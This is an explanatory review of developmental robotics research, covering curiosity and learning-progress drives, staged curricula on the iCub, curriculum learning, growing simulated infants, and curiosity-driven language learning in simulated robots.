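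The final version of this paper, by Forestier, Portelas and colleagues (2022), describes the method in general form. The robot keeps a memory of every movement it has tried and what happened to every object. It first chooses an object, favouring those with which it is making the most progress, and then a goal for that object. From its memory it takes the movement whose result was closest to the goal, alters it slightly and tries it. It scores the attempt as

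f = −‖g − o‖,

where g is the goal, o is the outcome and the bars denote the distance between them. If the goal is to push a ball 10 centimetres and it rolls 6, the score is −4. If the next attempt sends it 8 centimetres, the score rises to −2. Progress now means getting closer to chosen goals, where for the AIBO it meant making better predictions.

Learning to use tools requires one more technique. Suppose a movement already brings the robot's hand to a joystick. If the program changes the whole movement at random, the hand will probably miss the joystick next time, and the robot will learn nothing about what the joystick does. So the program looks for the moment when the object started to move and changes only the rest of the movement.

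Forestier and colleagues tested the method on Poppy Torso, a 3D-printed humanoid robot. Twenty numbers defined each movement of its left arm, which could reach two joysticks. One joystick controlled a small toy robot that could push a tennis ball. The ball turned on a light when it rolled fast enough and produced a sound when it hit the edge of its arena. To make the sound, Poppy had to use the joystick to make the toy robot push the ball. Poppy tracked 15 objects, but 8 were distractions that it could not affect, including two other toy robots that moved at random. The researchers also tested the method with a simulated arm that used sticks to fetch toys and in the video game Minecraft, where the program had to find a pickaxe and break through blocks to reach a cart.

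Robots that explored all the objects learned to control a target object far more efficiently than robots that practised only with the target. They also explored about as efficiently as robots that followed an order of tasks designed by an expert. A robot rarely hits the ball by chance, but one that has learned to use the joystick for its own sake already has most of the skill it needs. The 2017 version also compares the method with random arm movements and cites earlier experiments in which setting goals was more efficient. Random movement is a weak baseline here, though, for the reason the wheeled robot illustrates.

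Forestier and colleagues tested a variant of the robot that set goals and reused its memory in the usual way but chose the object at random. It performed surprisingly well, especially when there were no distractions. So much of the benefit seems to come from setting goals and building on past attempts, while learning progress helps mainly when the room contains things the robot cannot control, as in the television problem. A real home contains many such things.

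The designers of the Poppy experiment also built in more structure than those of the Playground Experiment. The AIBO's program drew its own boundaries between activities, using variables the engineers had chosen. Poppy learned harder skills than the AIBO, but it started with a system that tracked each of the 15 objects and treated each as a separate set of possible goals. The 2018 paper on goal spaces tried to reduce this help by having the program learn its own description of possible goals from watching another agent move things. *From Language to Drives* (2026) finds that most developmental systems still depend on designers for their high-level purposes.

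In *Towards Active Exploration and Flexible Goal Learning*, a doctoral thesis from Tampere University, Houbre (2026) argues that having one central mechanism manage all the goals and track progress on each makes learning inflexible and does not fit recent theories of cognition. Houbre's alternative uses simpler processes that work side by side. Habituation reduces the response to familiar things and so leads the robot to new goals, prediction error drives practice, and a separate mechanism keeps the robot on a goal for a while. A simulated arm with several objects in front of it explored better when these processes interacted. The result is promising, but the arm's world was much simpler than one with thousands of possible goals.

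### Choosing among thousands of goals

The main obstacle to using learning progress on a larger scale is that the program has to practise an activity several times before it can tell whether its errors are falling. This takes little time with three activities, but with 25,000, most of them impossible, the robot could spend all its time finding out which ones aren't worth trying. Storing the robot's experience is a smaller obstacle. Oudeyer and colleagues estimated in 2007 that three million cases, or about 34 days of continuous activity for the AIBO, would take up around 230 megabytes, and that the program could still make a prediction in a few milliseconds.

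Gaven, Carta and colleagues (2025) studied this case in *MAGELLAN*. Their agent is built on a small language model, a network trained on text, and acts in a simulated world described only in writing. It receives instructions to pick things up or to grow plants and animals. Many goals are impossible because the scene lacks something the agent needs. For example, the agent cannot grow a lion in a scene without water, because it needs water to grow plants first. Of the 25,000 goals, 80% were impossible and only 0.1% (about 25) involved growing a carnivore.

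Keeping a separate score for every goal would be slow, and regularly testing the agent on all of them would cost too much computing time. MAGELLAN instead trains a second copy of the language model to read a goal and estimate the agent's chance of success. When the agent improves at growing one plant, the estimates for similar plants rise too, even if it has not practised with them. The program also keeps older versions of this estimator and calculates

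absolute learning progress = |C(now) − C(earlier)|,

where C is the estimated chance of success at a goal. If the chance rises from 0.2 to 0.5, the result is 0.3. It is also 0.3 if the chance falls from 0.5 to 0.2, so the agent goes back to skills that it is losing. In the AIBO's program, a rising error counted as negative progress and drove the robot away.

Gaven and colleagues trained the agent for 500,000 episodes, eight times with different random starting points. Only MAGELLAN and a method that relied on groups of goals drawn up by experts reached at least 90% success in every category. With a separate score for each goal, the agent never mastered the carnivore goals. MAGELLAN also estimated the agent's success on goals it had never seen with an average error of 0.11, compared with 0.53 for the separate scores and 0.09 for the expert groups. Its error on unseen carnivore goals was much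 higher, at 0.30.

Language similarities can replace much of the experts' sorting of goals, but the method with expert groups still learned faster in this world. MAGELLAN explores by picking goals at random, and at first about four out of five are impossible. The experts had put all the impossible goals into one group and the rest into four others, so an agent that picks a group at random wastes only one attempt in five. The environment also supplied the list of goals and checked whether the agent had achieved them, so the agent chose goals but did not invent any. Gaven and colleagues warn against applying the results to open-ended learning in the real world.

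*Interleaved Multitask Learning with Energy Modulated Learning Progress* (2025) uses both learning progress and energy use to decide when a robot should switch between whole tasks. If energy use were ignored, the robot might use a lot of energy for a small improvement.

Larger language models can write their own goals in plain words. *LLM Agents Beyond Utility* (2025) explores such agents and concedes that their goals always depend on how someone built or prompted them, even if the prompt only tells them to be creative. *Is this machine playing?* (2026) similarly notes that in curiosity methods, an engineered signal such as learning progress still defines what counts as development. It examines what a capable agent does when no reward or curriculum marks any activity as worthwhile. Such an agent is a poor test of whether interests could develop from experience alone, because it has learned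 from a huge amount of human writing about what people find worth doing.

### Do infants seek learning progress?

Oudeyer and colleagues speculated that a drive for learning progress could explain some infant behavior, though they did not present their program as a model of human development. In the first two months, babies repeatedly kick their legs and wave their arms. The drive could explain this because a baby's own body is easier to predict than other people are. Once the baby has mastered these movements, the same drive would shift its attention to people and then, from about five months, to objects. Oudeyer and colleagues expected this drive to be only one of several.

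The best evidence comes from studies of where infants look. Altmann et al. (2024) cite a 2020 study by Poli and colleagues in which learning progress helped predict when infants looked at something and when they looked away, even after allowing for how predictable or surprising it was. This goes further than the Goldilocks effect, which concerns predictability alone. But other mechanisms can produce similar behaviour. In *Curiosity‐based learning in infants*, Twomey and Westermann (2017) found that their computer model did best when it chose whatever was most novel relative to its own current state. *Autonomous visual exploration creates developmental change in familiarity and novelty seeking behaviors* describes a model that moves from familiar to novel things, as infants do, without a separate drive to do so, although its connections are built to tell known things from unknown ones.

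Poli and colleagues tested how curiosity guides exploration in 275 infants aged 8 to 15 months, according to the abstract reprinted in MindBlog's *Curiosity shapes brain-like architectures and functions* (2026). They then built the same mechanisms into recurrent neural networks, whose activity feeds back into them over time, and let the networks choose among 20 cognitive tasks during training. The researchers also imposed physical constraints like those of a brain. The trained networks reproduced features of how human synapses develop and how the adult brain is organised, and they could combine skills in new ways.

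The group concludes that curiosity and these constraints are together sufficient to produce such features. The result is interesting for developmental robotics because the networks chose their own training instead of receiving it in a fixed order. It is weaker evidence about babies because, as MindBlog notes, a network can match selected properties of a brain without having developed in the same way, and two factors can be sufficient without infants depending on them.

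Matej Hoffmann, a roboticist at the Czech Technical University in Prague, doubts the more basic assumption that infants learn to control their bodies through intrinsically motivated exploration. He calls it a "common but unverified idea" in *Understanding infant development through baby humanoid robots*. His group follows infants over time as they move spontaneously, reach for a touch on their own skin and reach for objects they can see. It looks for signs that the spontaneous movements are exploratory or directed at a goal, and replays the infants' movements and sensations on baby-sized humanoid robots. *Telling Apart Motor Noise and Exploratory Behavior, in Early Development* (2018) explains why it is hard to tell by watching whether a movement is exploratory. A baby who repeatedly reaches for a toy may be exploring, or may be trying to grasp it without yet having the motor control to succeed.

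The work on looking does not resolve this objection. The infants in the 2026 study were at least eight months old, and moving the eyes towards something interesting is very different from learning to control an arm. The kicking experiment with the mobile is more relevant because younger babies moved their own limbs, but it did not measure whether they were learning faster when they kicked more.

Hoffmann co-wrote a paper that offers a partial reply. In *Computational models of the emergence of self-exploration in 2-month-old infants*, Spisak, Benad and colleagues (2025) accept that infants actively explore how their actions connect to effects before they have a full sense of agency. They used supervised and reinforcement learning to model one of the earliest experiments to show this, and in both models a growing memory was a key factor behind active exploration. Infants may therefore start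 to explore at around two months partly because they can remember what they did long enough to connect it with what followed. Any drive for learning progress would need that memory too, since the AIBO's program could not measure progress without its list of past errors.

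## The iCub and staged curricula

The AIBO's program found its own order of activities, but a designer can also build the order in. A staged curriculum starts by limiting a robot's senses, movements or tasks, then lifts the limits one by one. Infants have similar limits at first. Law, Shaw and colleagues (2014), in *A psychology based approach for longitudinal development in cognitive robotics*, drew up a timeline of them from earlier studies of babies. A one-month-old has only enough muscle tone for brief head movements. At around three months, babies who are starting to reach keep the elbow locked and move the trunk to bring the hand closer to a target. Law and colleagues think such limits make learning easier because the baby has fewer things to coordinate at once.

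### Lift-Constraint, Act, Saturate

Mark Lee's group at Aberystwyth University turned this idea into a general method, which *Staged Competence Learning in Developmental Robotics* (2007) summarises as "Lift-Constraint, Act, Saturate". It works as a loop:

1. The designer restricts most of the robot's joints and senses, then frees one group.
2. The robot acts, drawn by whatever is new to it, and records which movements go with which sensations.
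3. When the robot finds little that is new, the next restriction is due to be lifted, and the robot starts exploring again.

In *Developmental Learning for Autonomous Robots*, Lee, Meng and Chao (2007) tried this on a two-jointed arm that swept a few centimetres above a table. The program mapped arm positions with small overlapping circles, called fields, and treated all positions in one field as the same. It gave each new sensation a high excitation value, which fell with time and repetition. The robot repeated the action that had accompanied the most exciting sensation, and moved spontaneously when nothing was exciting.

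The researchers first switched off the sensor in the fingertip, so the arm did not respond to objects or pushed them away. By its hundredth trial, the arm had discovered 54 fields along the edge of its reach, about 85% of the number possible there. Discovery then levelled off, which was the signal to switch on the sensor. Once objects were on the table, the arm stopped when it met one, touched it repeatedly and began to fill in the middle of the map.

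The group also compared maps with large and small fields. Large fields let the robot cover its whole space quickly but made its movements imprecise, while small ones needed much more exploration. The best approach was to start with the largest fields and switch to smaller ones once the robot had visited all the largest ones.

A plateau is a sensible trigger because it depends on what the robot has learned rather than on elapsed time. The designer still decides which restriction comes next and how flat the curve must be before the robot moves on.

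### From eye movements to play

The group's longest experiments used the iCub, a child-sized humanoid robot with 53 independent directions of movement. Law and colleagues used 15 of them, in the eyes, neck, torso and arms, and aimed to reproduce roughly the first six months of an infant's motor development. They published two versions in 2014. The shorter one, *From Saccades to Grasping* (Law, Shaw and colleagues, 2014), reports a 170-minute run with the following releases.

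| What the robot gained | Trigger | Minute |
|---|---|---|
| Eye movement | Start of the experiment | 0 |
| Neck movement | Good enough control of the eyes | 20 |
| Arm movement | Good enough control of gaze | 60 |
| Use of vision in reaching | Good enough map of felt arm positions | 90 |
| Release from the grasp reflex | Good enough reaching | 100 |
| Deliberate grasping | Good enough hand-eye coordination | 110 |
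| Torso movement | Good enough hand-eye coordination | 120 |
| Long-term memory for actions | Good enough grasping | 130 |

A program could check these thresholds, for example by measuring how densely the robot has filled a map, but in this run the experimenters monitored the robot and its map densities and chose the release times themselves. In the longer version, which took 230 minutes on the robot, internal measures triggered the releases at thresholds suggested by earlier experiments.

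In the first stage, the robot learns to look at things. An object appears away from the centre of the camera image, the robot moves its eyes, and the program links the object's position to the movement that centres it. The robot made accurate eye movements after three minutes.

Neck movements are harder to learn than eye movements because the iCub has a reflex, modelled on the human one, that turns the eyes back as the head moves. The object therefore stays in the centre of view, and the image hardly changes. The program has to infer the effect of a neck movement from how far the eyes turned, which requires a good map of eye movements. Eye movements therefore come first because of how the system works, as well as because infants develop in that order. Coordinated movements of the eyes and head appeared at minute 35.

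Once the robot can look straight at something, the direction of its gaze and the angle between its two eyes give the object's position in space. The robot then looks at its hand in many positions and links each one to the arm posture it senses. Later it learns how leaning or turning at the waist brings a distant object within reach. Moving at the waist doesn't disturb the link between eye and hand, because the head and shoulders move together. When an object was still too far away, the failed reach looked to an observer like pointing.

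In the last stage, the robot stores short rules called schemas, each made up of a situation, an action and a result. The group showed it a green object and recorded what it learned.

| Time (min:s) | New schema |
|---|---|
| 0:18 | Reaching to this object's position produces a touch |
| 0:50 | Reaching to any coloured object produces a touch |
| 1:56 | Closing the hand while touching the object leads to holding it |
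| 2:19 | Reaching elsewhere while holding the object moves it |
| 3:42 | Opening the hand lets the object go |

No one had given the robot the goal of moving objects. It grew less interested in touching, and the feeling of touch matched its memory of closing its own hand, so it tried a grasp. But the designers had programmed the grasping action and let the robot generalise from very few examples so it would learn quickly. By minute 210 of the longer run, the robot was placing one object on top of another. Its reaching was accurate to about a centimetre, enough to grasp objects 6 to 8 centimetres wide.

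### What the stages contributed

These runs show that a robot can learn a long sequence of skills in an afternoon, but not that the stages made it learn faster. Stages could help in at least three ways.

One way a staged curriculum can help is by making the search easier. Suppose a robot's eyes move in three directions and its neck in two, with ten settings for each direction. If the robot has to try every combination, there are 10⁵ = 100,000 of them. If it can learn the eyes first and then the neck, there are only 10³ + 10² = 1,100. This saving depends on what it learned about its eyes remaining valid once the head starts to move.

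Stages might also reduce the data a robot needs, by directing its practice to movements it learns more from. The two explanations overlap in the example above, since a robot with fewer combinations to search also makes fewer movements. To separate them, an experimenter can give two learners the same data in different orders and see whether one finds a better solution or finds it with less computation. Any difference would then come from the search. If the learners collect their own data, the experimenter also has to compare what they collected. Third, stages might protect the hardware, because a robot that can move only its eyes can't hit itself with its arm.

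Law and colleagues ran seven one-hour sessions with the iCub, each with a different release time for the neck, ten minutes apart. The robot formed the most links in its map of head movements when they waited 10 to 20 minutes. If they freed the neck at the start, the head could not learn correct movements until the eye map was partly formed, and learning was slower overall. If they waited longer than 20 minutes, less of the hour was left for learning head movements. In this comparison they counted links in the map and did not measure how accurately the robot looked at things.

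Another test shows that a restriction can hinder learning by limiting the data a robot receives. With a fixed head and only one stationary target, the robot could make only small eye movements without losing sight of it, and its eye map stalled at about 50% coverage. When Law and colleagues freed the head, the target began to appear in new parts of the image and coverage rose to about 80%.

The arm experiment gives the clearest evidence of how staging affects the data a robot collects. A simulated robot first spent ten minutes moving its arms, without vision, in a simple model of the womb, and stored the postures in which it touched the wall. It then returned to these postures to look at its hand and try small movements. After ten minutes of this practice, it had 36 fields with an average of 8.4 recorded movements each, or about 300 in all. Without the womb stage, it had 22 fields with an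 average of 15.9 each, or about 350. The staged robot recorded slightly fewer movements but spread them over more of its space.

The wider spread made the robot's movements more direct when it reached for 24 targets. With the womb stage, its hand travelled on average 7.5% further than the straight-line distance. This rose to 49.5% without the womb stage, and to 79.5% when the robot also skipped practice in watching its hand. Law and colleagues gave all three versions the same learning time, although this may not include the ten minutes of the womb stage.

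In the comparison closest to unrestricted learning, a simulated robot learned to touch objects anywhere within reach or point to those outside it. It stored 227 schemas when it learned in stages and 19,244 when it didn't. Both versions could generalise from particular cases. The staged version has far fewer schemas to search when it chooses an action, but that doesn't show that it chooses better actions. The group used simulation because learning without stages took too many actions for a real robot. They also thought it impractical for the iCub to learn all 15 directions of movement at once, so they had no unstaged run of the whole sequence to compare with the staged one.

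### Freezing and freeing joints

Other robot studies kept the task fixed and varied the number of joints the robot could move. They tested the Soviet physiologist Nikolai Bernstein's proposal that people learning a movement first hold the joints furthest from the trunk stiff, then later free them and use their natural motion. In *Adaptivity through Physical Immaturity* and related work, Lungarella and Berthouze (2002) had a small suspended humanoid robot learn to swing back and forth. The robot explored the possible movements more efficiently when it started with fewer joints free to move.

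Two years later, in *Motor Skill Acquisition Under Environmental Perturbations*, Berthouze and Lungarella (2004) repeated the experiment with a nonlinear force added to the robot's surroundings. Freezing the joints once and then freeing them no longer gave the best performance, and the robot had to alternate between freezing and freeing them. Lee and colleagues cite both studies in support of constraints, but the later one also points to a weakness in a curriculum that only lifts them, because a robot may need to go back to a simpler way of moving if conditions become harder.

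### Starting small

The best-known claim that learners benefit from early limits comes from research on language learning. Elman (1993), in *Learning and Development in Neural Networks*, trained a small recurrent network to predict the next word in sentences from an artificial grammar. Some sentences were simple, and others contained clauses inside clauses. In "the boys who chase the dog run", for example, the verb "run" must agree with "boys" and not with the nearer word "dog".

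The network failed when Elman trained it on the full mixture from the start. It succeeded when he began with only simple sentences and then increased the share of complex ones. It also succeeded on the full mixture when he wiped its memory every three or four words at first and gradually lengthened the interval. This second method closely resembles constraint lifting in a robot, because the sentences stay the same while the learner's limits change. Elman argued that a short memory filters out the long sentences at first, so the network learns the basic patterns, which give it a good starting point for learning the rest.

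Rohde and Plaut (1999) found the opposite in *Language Acquisition in the Absence of Explicit Negative Evidence*. Their networks learned similar artificial languages from the full mixture, without simplified sentences or a limited memory. When they made the languages more like English by adding rules about meaning, such as which nouns could go with which verbs, starting small hindered learning. They also failed to reproduce Elman's advantage from starting small on a grammar like his. One likely reason was the size of the initial random connection weights, since a network that starts with very small weights can train for a long time without progress.

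If so, Elman's network failed on the full mixture because of a training setting, and starting small was one way around this. In any test of a curriculum, the unstaged learner may do badly because nobody has tuned it as carefully as the staged one. The same doubt applies to the iCub, where one group designed both versions.

### Later tests in machine learning

Wu, Dyer and Neyshabur (2021) ran a much larger test in *When Do Curricula Work?* They trained image-recognition networks with thousands of orderings of the training data. Some orderings went from easy examples to hard ones, some from hard to easy, and some were random, with the training set growing over time in all three groups. On standard datasets, ordering by difficulty helped only marginally, and random order did as well or better. Putting easy examples first did help when training time was short or some labels were wrong.

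These results count against the idea that networks generally need an easy start to find a good solution. They fit the narrower claim that a good order saves time and keeps misleading examples out of early training. Results for language have been similar. In the 2023 BabyLM Challenge, teams trained language models on no more than 100 million words, and many tried a curriculum. Warstadt, Mueller and colleagues (2023) report in *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* that these attempts were largely unsuccessful, though some brought modest improvements.

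For some problems, the order of training examples does change the search. Abbe, Cornacchia and Lotfi (2023) studied one in *Provable Advantage of Curriculum Learning on Parity Targets with Mixed Inputs*. A network sees a string of binary digits and has to decide whether the number of 1s in certain positions is odd or even, without being told which positions matter. Some strings contain very few 1s, which makes the effect of each digit easier to see, and others contain many. The researchers proved that in some cases a network trained first on the strings with few 1s can learn the rule in fewer steps than networks trained on the same mixture in random order would need. The examples come from the same distribution in both cases, so the advantage comes from an easier search, not better data. The problem is artificial, chosen because mathematicians can analyse it.

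None of these networks affected its own training data, whereas restricting a robot also changes the data it collects, as fixing the iCub's neck did. The results are therefore a good reason to doubt that easy-to-hard order helps in general, but they don't rule out a benefit for robots that collect their own data.

### Bodies and senses that grow

A growing body is another kind of staged curriculum. *Morphological Change in Machines Accelerates the Evolution of Robust Behavior* (Bongard, 2011) compared growing and fixed bodies by evolving controllers for simulated robots that had to move towards a target. In one condition, the robots began their lives with an eel-like body and grew legs, and later generations gradually lost the eel-like stage. In the other, they had legs throughout. The populations with changing bodies evolved a way of walking for the final, legged body sooner, and it was more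 robust. Since both groups ended with the same body, this is good evidence that an early body can guide the search for a controller. However, the search took place over many generations, whereas an infant has to learn within one lifetime.

In *Potential Downside of High Initial Visual Acuity* (2018), Vogelsang, Gilad-Gutnick and colleagues used image-recognition networks to test the effect of eyesight that improves over time. They trained the networks to recognise faces from blurred images, sharp images, or one followed by the other. Networks that began with blurred faces learned to combine information from larger areas of the image and recognised faces better across a range of resolutions.

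Jang and Tong (2021) tried the same idea on both faces and objects in *Convolutional Neural Networks Trained with a Developmental Sequence of Blurry to Clear Images*. Networks trained on faces could still cope with blur after training moved on to sharp images, but those trained on objects lost that ability, so the benefit of starting with blurred images depends on the visual task. In these experiments, the stages changed what the networks could do at the end of training, which is a different benefit from reaching the same ability with less data.

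Researchers can vary the body and senses together in MIMo, a simulated infant that the BabyBench competition also uses. *MIMo grows! Simulating body and sensory development in a multimodal infant model* (López, Lenz and colleagues, 2025) describes a version whose body can be set to any age from birth to 24 months. Its size is based on measurements of real infants, its strength increases with the volume of each body part, and its vision sharpens with age. Researchers can also delay the signals between its senses, controller and muscles.

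The group tested how these delays affect learning by having MIMo use reinforcement learning to touch a stationary target with its right hand, with sensory delays of 0, 50 or 200 milliseconds. It learned the task in every condition, but took longer when the delay was longer, and at 200 milliseconds its movements were unsteady. The delay stayed the same throughout each run, so the experiment doesn't show what happens when a delay shrinks as the robot learns. López and colleagues also measured how quickly MIMo could lift its head and one leg at different ages, and found that it became faster as it grew. This test involved no learning, because MIMo's muscles were set to full power.

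*Embodiment Shapes Rolling Behavior in a Multimodal Infant Model* (2026) uses MIMo to study how babies roll from their backs onto their fronts, which they usually begin to do between two and seven months. It compares bodies aged 1, 3, 6 and 9 months, each with 46 directions of movement and senses of joint position and balance. Comparing ages can show how body shape and strength affect rolling. To test whether growth helps learning, researchers would also need to compare a learner that keeps its skills as its body ages from one to nine months with one that gets the same amount of practice entirely in the nine-month body.

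### Protecting the robot

Safety is the easiest of the three explanations to believe, but it has the least experimental support. Law and colleagues started the iCub's reaches with its hand near its head, which limited collisions with other objects, and more direct paths to a target should also reduce the risk of damage. But the iCub learned to use its arms in simulation, and the results were then transferred to the real robot, so they did not rely on stages to keep it safe during this part of the learning. An unstaged learner could do the same, so protecting the hardware is a reason for stages only when the robot has to practise on its real body. A direct test would count collisions, falls and worn-out motors with and without the restrictions, at the same level of final skill. None of the experiments with the iCub, the swinging robot or MIMo made that comparison.

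## A simulated robot that learns commands through curiosity

SAIL could follow a spoken command only after a teacher had paired that command with the right movement. A child who knows "push", "red" and "ball" can usually push a red ball on request without having heard the three words together. This ability to understand new combinations of familiar parts is called compositional generalisation. Tinker, Doya and Tani, of the Okinawa Institute of Science and Technology (OIST), tested whether a robot can acquire it by exploring, and whether curiosity helps. *Science Advances* published the final version of their 2025 paper, *Curiosity-Driven Development of Action and Language in Robots Through Self-Exploration*, in July 2026.

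### The robot and its 180 commands

The robot exists only in a physics simulator. It resembles a truck crane, with two wheels and an arm that swings sideways and up and down. Its camera records the colour and distance of each pixel in a 16 by 16 image. It also has 16 touch sensors and senses the position and speed of its arm joints.

Each command combines one of six verbs, one of six colours and one of five shapes, which makes 180 commands. Tinker and colleagues wrote a rule for each verb.

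| Verb | What counts as success |
|---|---|
| Watch | Face the object from 6 to 10 metres away for six steps |
| Be near | Face it from less than 6 metres, without touching it, for five steps |
| Touch the top | Keep the hand on it, at least 3.75 metres above the floor, for three steps |
| Push forward | Push it more than 0.1 metres ahead, for three steps |
| Push left, push right | Push it more than 0.2 metres sideways with the wheels turning slowly, so that the arm does the work, for three steps |

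In each trial, the robot is in an arena with the object named in the command and one other object. It receives the command at every step as three ready-made words, so it never has to pick words out of speech. The trial ends when the robot succeeds, which earns it an outside reward, or after 30 steps.

A simulated tutor also names whatever the robot achieves. If the command is to watch the red pillar and the robot pushes the blue cone to the left, it gets no reward for this but hears "push left blue cone".

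The researchers used 60 of the commands in training and kept the other 120 for testing. They don't mention limiting the tutor to those 60, so the robot may have heard some of the other 120 after carrying them out by accident. An "untrained" command is therefore one the robot had never been told to carry out before testing.

### Rewards for surprise and varied movement

The robot's network has three parts. A forward model predicts the next sensations, including the tutor's words, from the current ones and the robot's movement. An actor chooses the movements. A critic estimates how much reward will follow each movement, and the actor learns to choose movements with high estimates.

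The forward model uses internal variables to represent the robot's situation. Before each observation it computes a probability distribution for them, called the prior, and afterwards a revised one, called the posterior. The curiosity reward is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two, which measures how much the observation changed the network's estimate. For two bell curves with a standard deviation of 1, the divergence is half the squared distance between their centres, so it is 0.02 if an observation moves the centre from 0 to 0.2, and 2 if it moves the centre from 0 to 2.

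At each step, the robot's total reward is

r + ηD + αH.

In this formula, r is the outside reward, D is the divergence and H is the entropy of the actor's choices. Entropy is higher when the actor's movements are more varied. The weight η sets how much curiosity counts, and α sets how much variety counts. The researchers gave each sense its own η: 1 for touch and for the arm joints, 0.3 for the tutor's words and 0.03 for vision. A divergence of 2 adds 2 to the reward if it is in touch, but only 0.06 if it is in vision.

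The design comes from active inference, a neuroscience theory that perception and action both serve to reduce a quantity called free energy. For the forward model, free energy is D minus a measure of prediction accuracy, so training pushes the model to predict well while revising its estimates as little as possible. The actor is rewarded for finding observations that make the model revise its estimates. In OIST's *Curious robots mimic how children can learn to understand language*, Tinker gives the example of eating a small dark square that looks like chocolate but turns out to be licorice. The forward model learns from such surprises until they are no longer surprising, and the actor then has to find new ones.

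The divergence can be computed after a single observation, unlike learning progress, the reward used for the AIBO. In principle, it also avoids rewarding a robot for continuing to watch television snow. Once a network has learned that the picture is random, a new frame should hardly change its internal estimates, even though it still cannot predict the pixels. These experiments did not test this, because the arena contained nothing like the television.

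### What curiosity changed

Tinker and colleagues trained ten robots at each of three levels of curiosity. After 60,000 trials, robots with full curiosity succeeded on 85.1% of commands they had not been trained on, compared with 41% for robots without curiosity. Robots that were curious about their own senses but not about the tutor's words scored between the two, so part of the benefit came from rewarding the robot for making the tutor say something unexpected.

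The robots without curiosity caught up after 120,000 trials, reaching 80.8%, so curiosity roughly halved the training needed but was not essential. The comparison is fair because the robots had the same body, network and tutor, and those without curiosity still received the outside reward and the bonus for varied movement. None of the experiments removed that bonus, so they don't show how much it contributed.

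Curiosity helped most with complex tasks such as pushing, according to OIST's *Success rate of robots with and without curiosity* (2026). To push an object left, the robot has to find the right one, drive to it and move it in the right direction. Even with full curiosity, pushing left and right developed more slowly than the other actions. The other four actions developed at about the same speed, although Tinker and colleagues had expected simple actions to come before complex ones. For example, "push forward" came no later than "watch", even though the robot has to reach an object before pushing it.

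Midway through training, the curious robots often knocked objects over instead of following the command. Tinker notes that no task required this and calls it play. The robots received a reward for surprising touch sensations, and knocking things over is a good way to get them, which could explain the behavior even though it resembles a child's.

Learning to predict may have mattered as much as curiosity. The group also trained a standard reinforcement learning network that had a memory but no forward model. When trained on all six verbs, it succeeded on almost none of the commands, while robots with a forward model did much better even without curiosity. When trained on only three verbs, the standard network succeeded on about 59% of untrained commands. The researchers tried various settings for this network but do not claim that their design outperforms other methods in general.

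They also let a fully trained robot sense the real arena only at the first step of a trial, then fed its own predictions back to it. It still touched the top of a yellow pillar. When tested halfway through training, the same robot wandered off and "saw" an object that did not exist.

### Why the size of the vocabulary matters

The linguist Noam Chomsky argued that children hear too little language to explain how much they learn, a problem known as the poverty of the stimulus. Part of the difficulty is that the number of possible combinations grows much faster than the number of words. A thousand verbs, a thousand adjectives and a thousand nouns make 3,000 words but a billion possible commands. A learner that had to hear even a small fixed share of all commands would need too many examples, but the task would be manageable if the number it needed grew only with the number of words.

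Tinker and colleagues repeated the experiment with smaller vocabularies, always training on a third of the possible commands. With 180 possible commands, the robots succeeded on 85.1% of the untrained ones. With 48, they succeeded on only 29% (about 25% in the paper's discussion and OIST's announcement). Success rates on trained commands were equally high in both cases, so the robots with few words could perform the actions but had not learned to recombine the words.

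A larger language can be easier to generalise because a third of a larger set of commands contains more examples of each word. The large vocabulary had 17 words (counting a phrase such as "push left" as one) and 60 training commands, or about 3.5 commands per word. The small one had 11 words and 16 training commands, or about 1.5 per word. The small vocabulary also had a harder mix of verbs, since two of its four were pushing left and pushing right.

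An earlier study from the same institute varied both vocabulary size and the number of examples, which helps to separate their effects. *Development of Compositionality and Generalization through Interactive Learning of Language and Action* (Vijayaraghavan, Queißer and colleagues, 2024; published in *Science Robotics* in 2025) used a real robot arm and 5-centimetre blocks in five colours. The arm performed eight actions: grasping a block, moving it in one of four directions, or putting it on a green, blue or yellow block. A programmed controller moved the arm while the researchers recorded its joint angles and 64-by-64-pixel video. They made ten recordings for each of the 40 combinations of colour and action, 400 in all.

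Their network learned to reproduce the recordings and the matching sentences together. It summarised each sentence in a list of ten numbers, and the part that predicted images and movements had to produce nearly the same list. As a result, similar actions got similar numbers, and when the training was varied enough, the actions formed much the same pattern for every colour. To plan for a new sentence, the program adjusted the network's internal state until it produced that sentence, then used the accompanying images and joint angles as the plan.

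The table gives the average error of these plans for combinations not in the training data. The number of trained combinations per word is calculated from the study's figures and again counts each action as one word.

| Colours × actions | Combinations trained | Trained combinations per word | Error on untrained combinations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 × 3 | 3 of 9 | 0.5 | 0.1226 |
| 3 × 3 | 7 of 9 | 1.2 | 0.0655 |
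| 5 × 8 | 16 of 40 | 1.2 | 0.0710 |
| 5 × 8 | 24 of 40 | 1.8 | 0.0500 |
| 5 × 8 | 32 of 40 | 2.5 | 0.0361 |

In the two middle rows, both with 1.2 combinations per word, one network trained on 78% of its combinations and the other on only 40%, but their errors were similar. Across all twelve versions that Vijayaraghavan and colleagues tested, the error almost always fell as the number of combinations per word rose. This supports the suggestion in both studies that the training a learner needs may grow with the total number of words rather than the number of possible combinations. It also explains the vocabulary result more simply, because the robots with more words had more examples of each. OIST's *New, embodied AI reveals how robots and toddlers learn to understand* makes a similar point about children, who should learn "red" faster from many red objects than from one red truck. But 13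 words is a very small vocabulary, and neither study tested whether the pattern holds for hundreds.

The arm study used static training, since the network never influenced which movements the researchers recorded. Vijayaraghavan and colleagues also never ran the plans on the arm. Each plan took several minutes to compute, and an error of one pixel could put the hand several centimetres off. When the network failed, it usually planned a smooth movement with the wrong block or the wrong action, so the average error understates the failures. Removing the network's visual attention mechanism and two visual memories raised the error in the predicted images for untrained combinations from 0.0249 to 0.0960.

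Tinker and colleagues suggest that curiosity-driven learning is more powerful than this kind of supervised training. They contrast their robots' rise to 85% with the arm network's rise from 57% to 71% as its vocabulary grew. However, the 85% measures how often a robot carried out a command, while the arm network's percentages (59% and 71% in the 2024 manuscript) measure how often it correctly named a movement it observed. The bodies, sentences and amounts of training also differed. The evidence for curiosity comes from comparing robots with and without it in the same arena.

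### Learning exceptions

Children often get an irregular word right, then wrong, then right again. A child who says "went" may switch to "goed" after learning the rule for the past tense, and later return to "went". Psychologists call this U-shaped learning because a graph of the child's accuracy over time falls and then rises.

To see whether robots do the same, Tinker and colleagues swapped the meanings of two commands. The robot got the reward for "watch magenta pillar" only if it went near the green pole, and the reward for "be near green pole" only if it watched the magenta pillar. Success on these commands rose, fell and rose again in nine of ten robots, but rose steadily in all ten robots trained without the swap. The scoring method could count a dip as small as 3% of a robot's own range, so the contrast between the two groups is more convincing than the count of nine alone.

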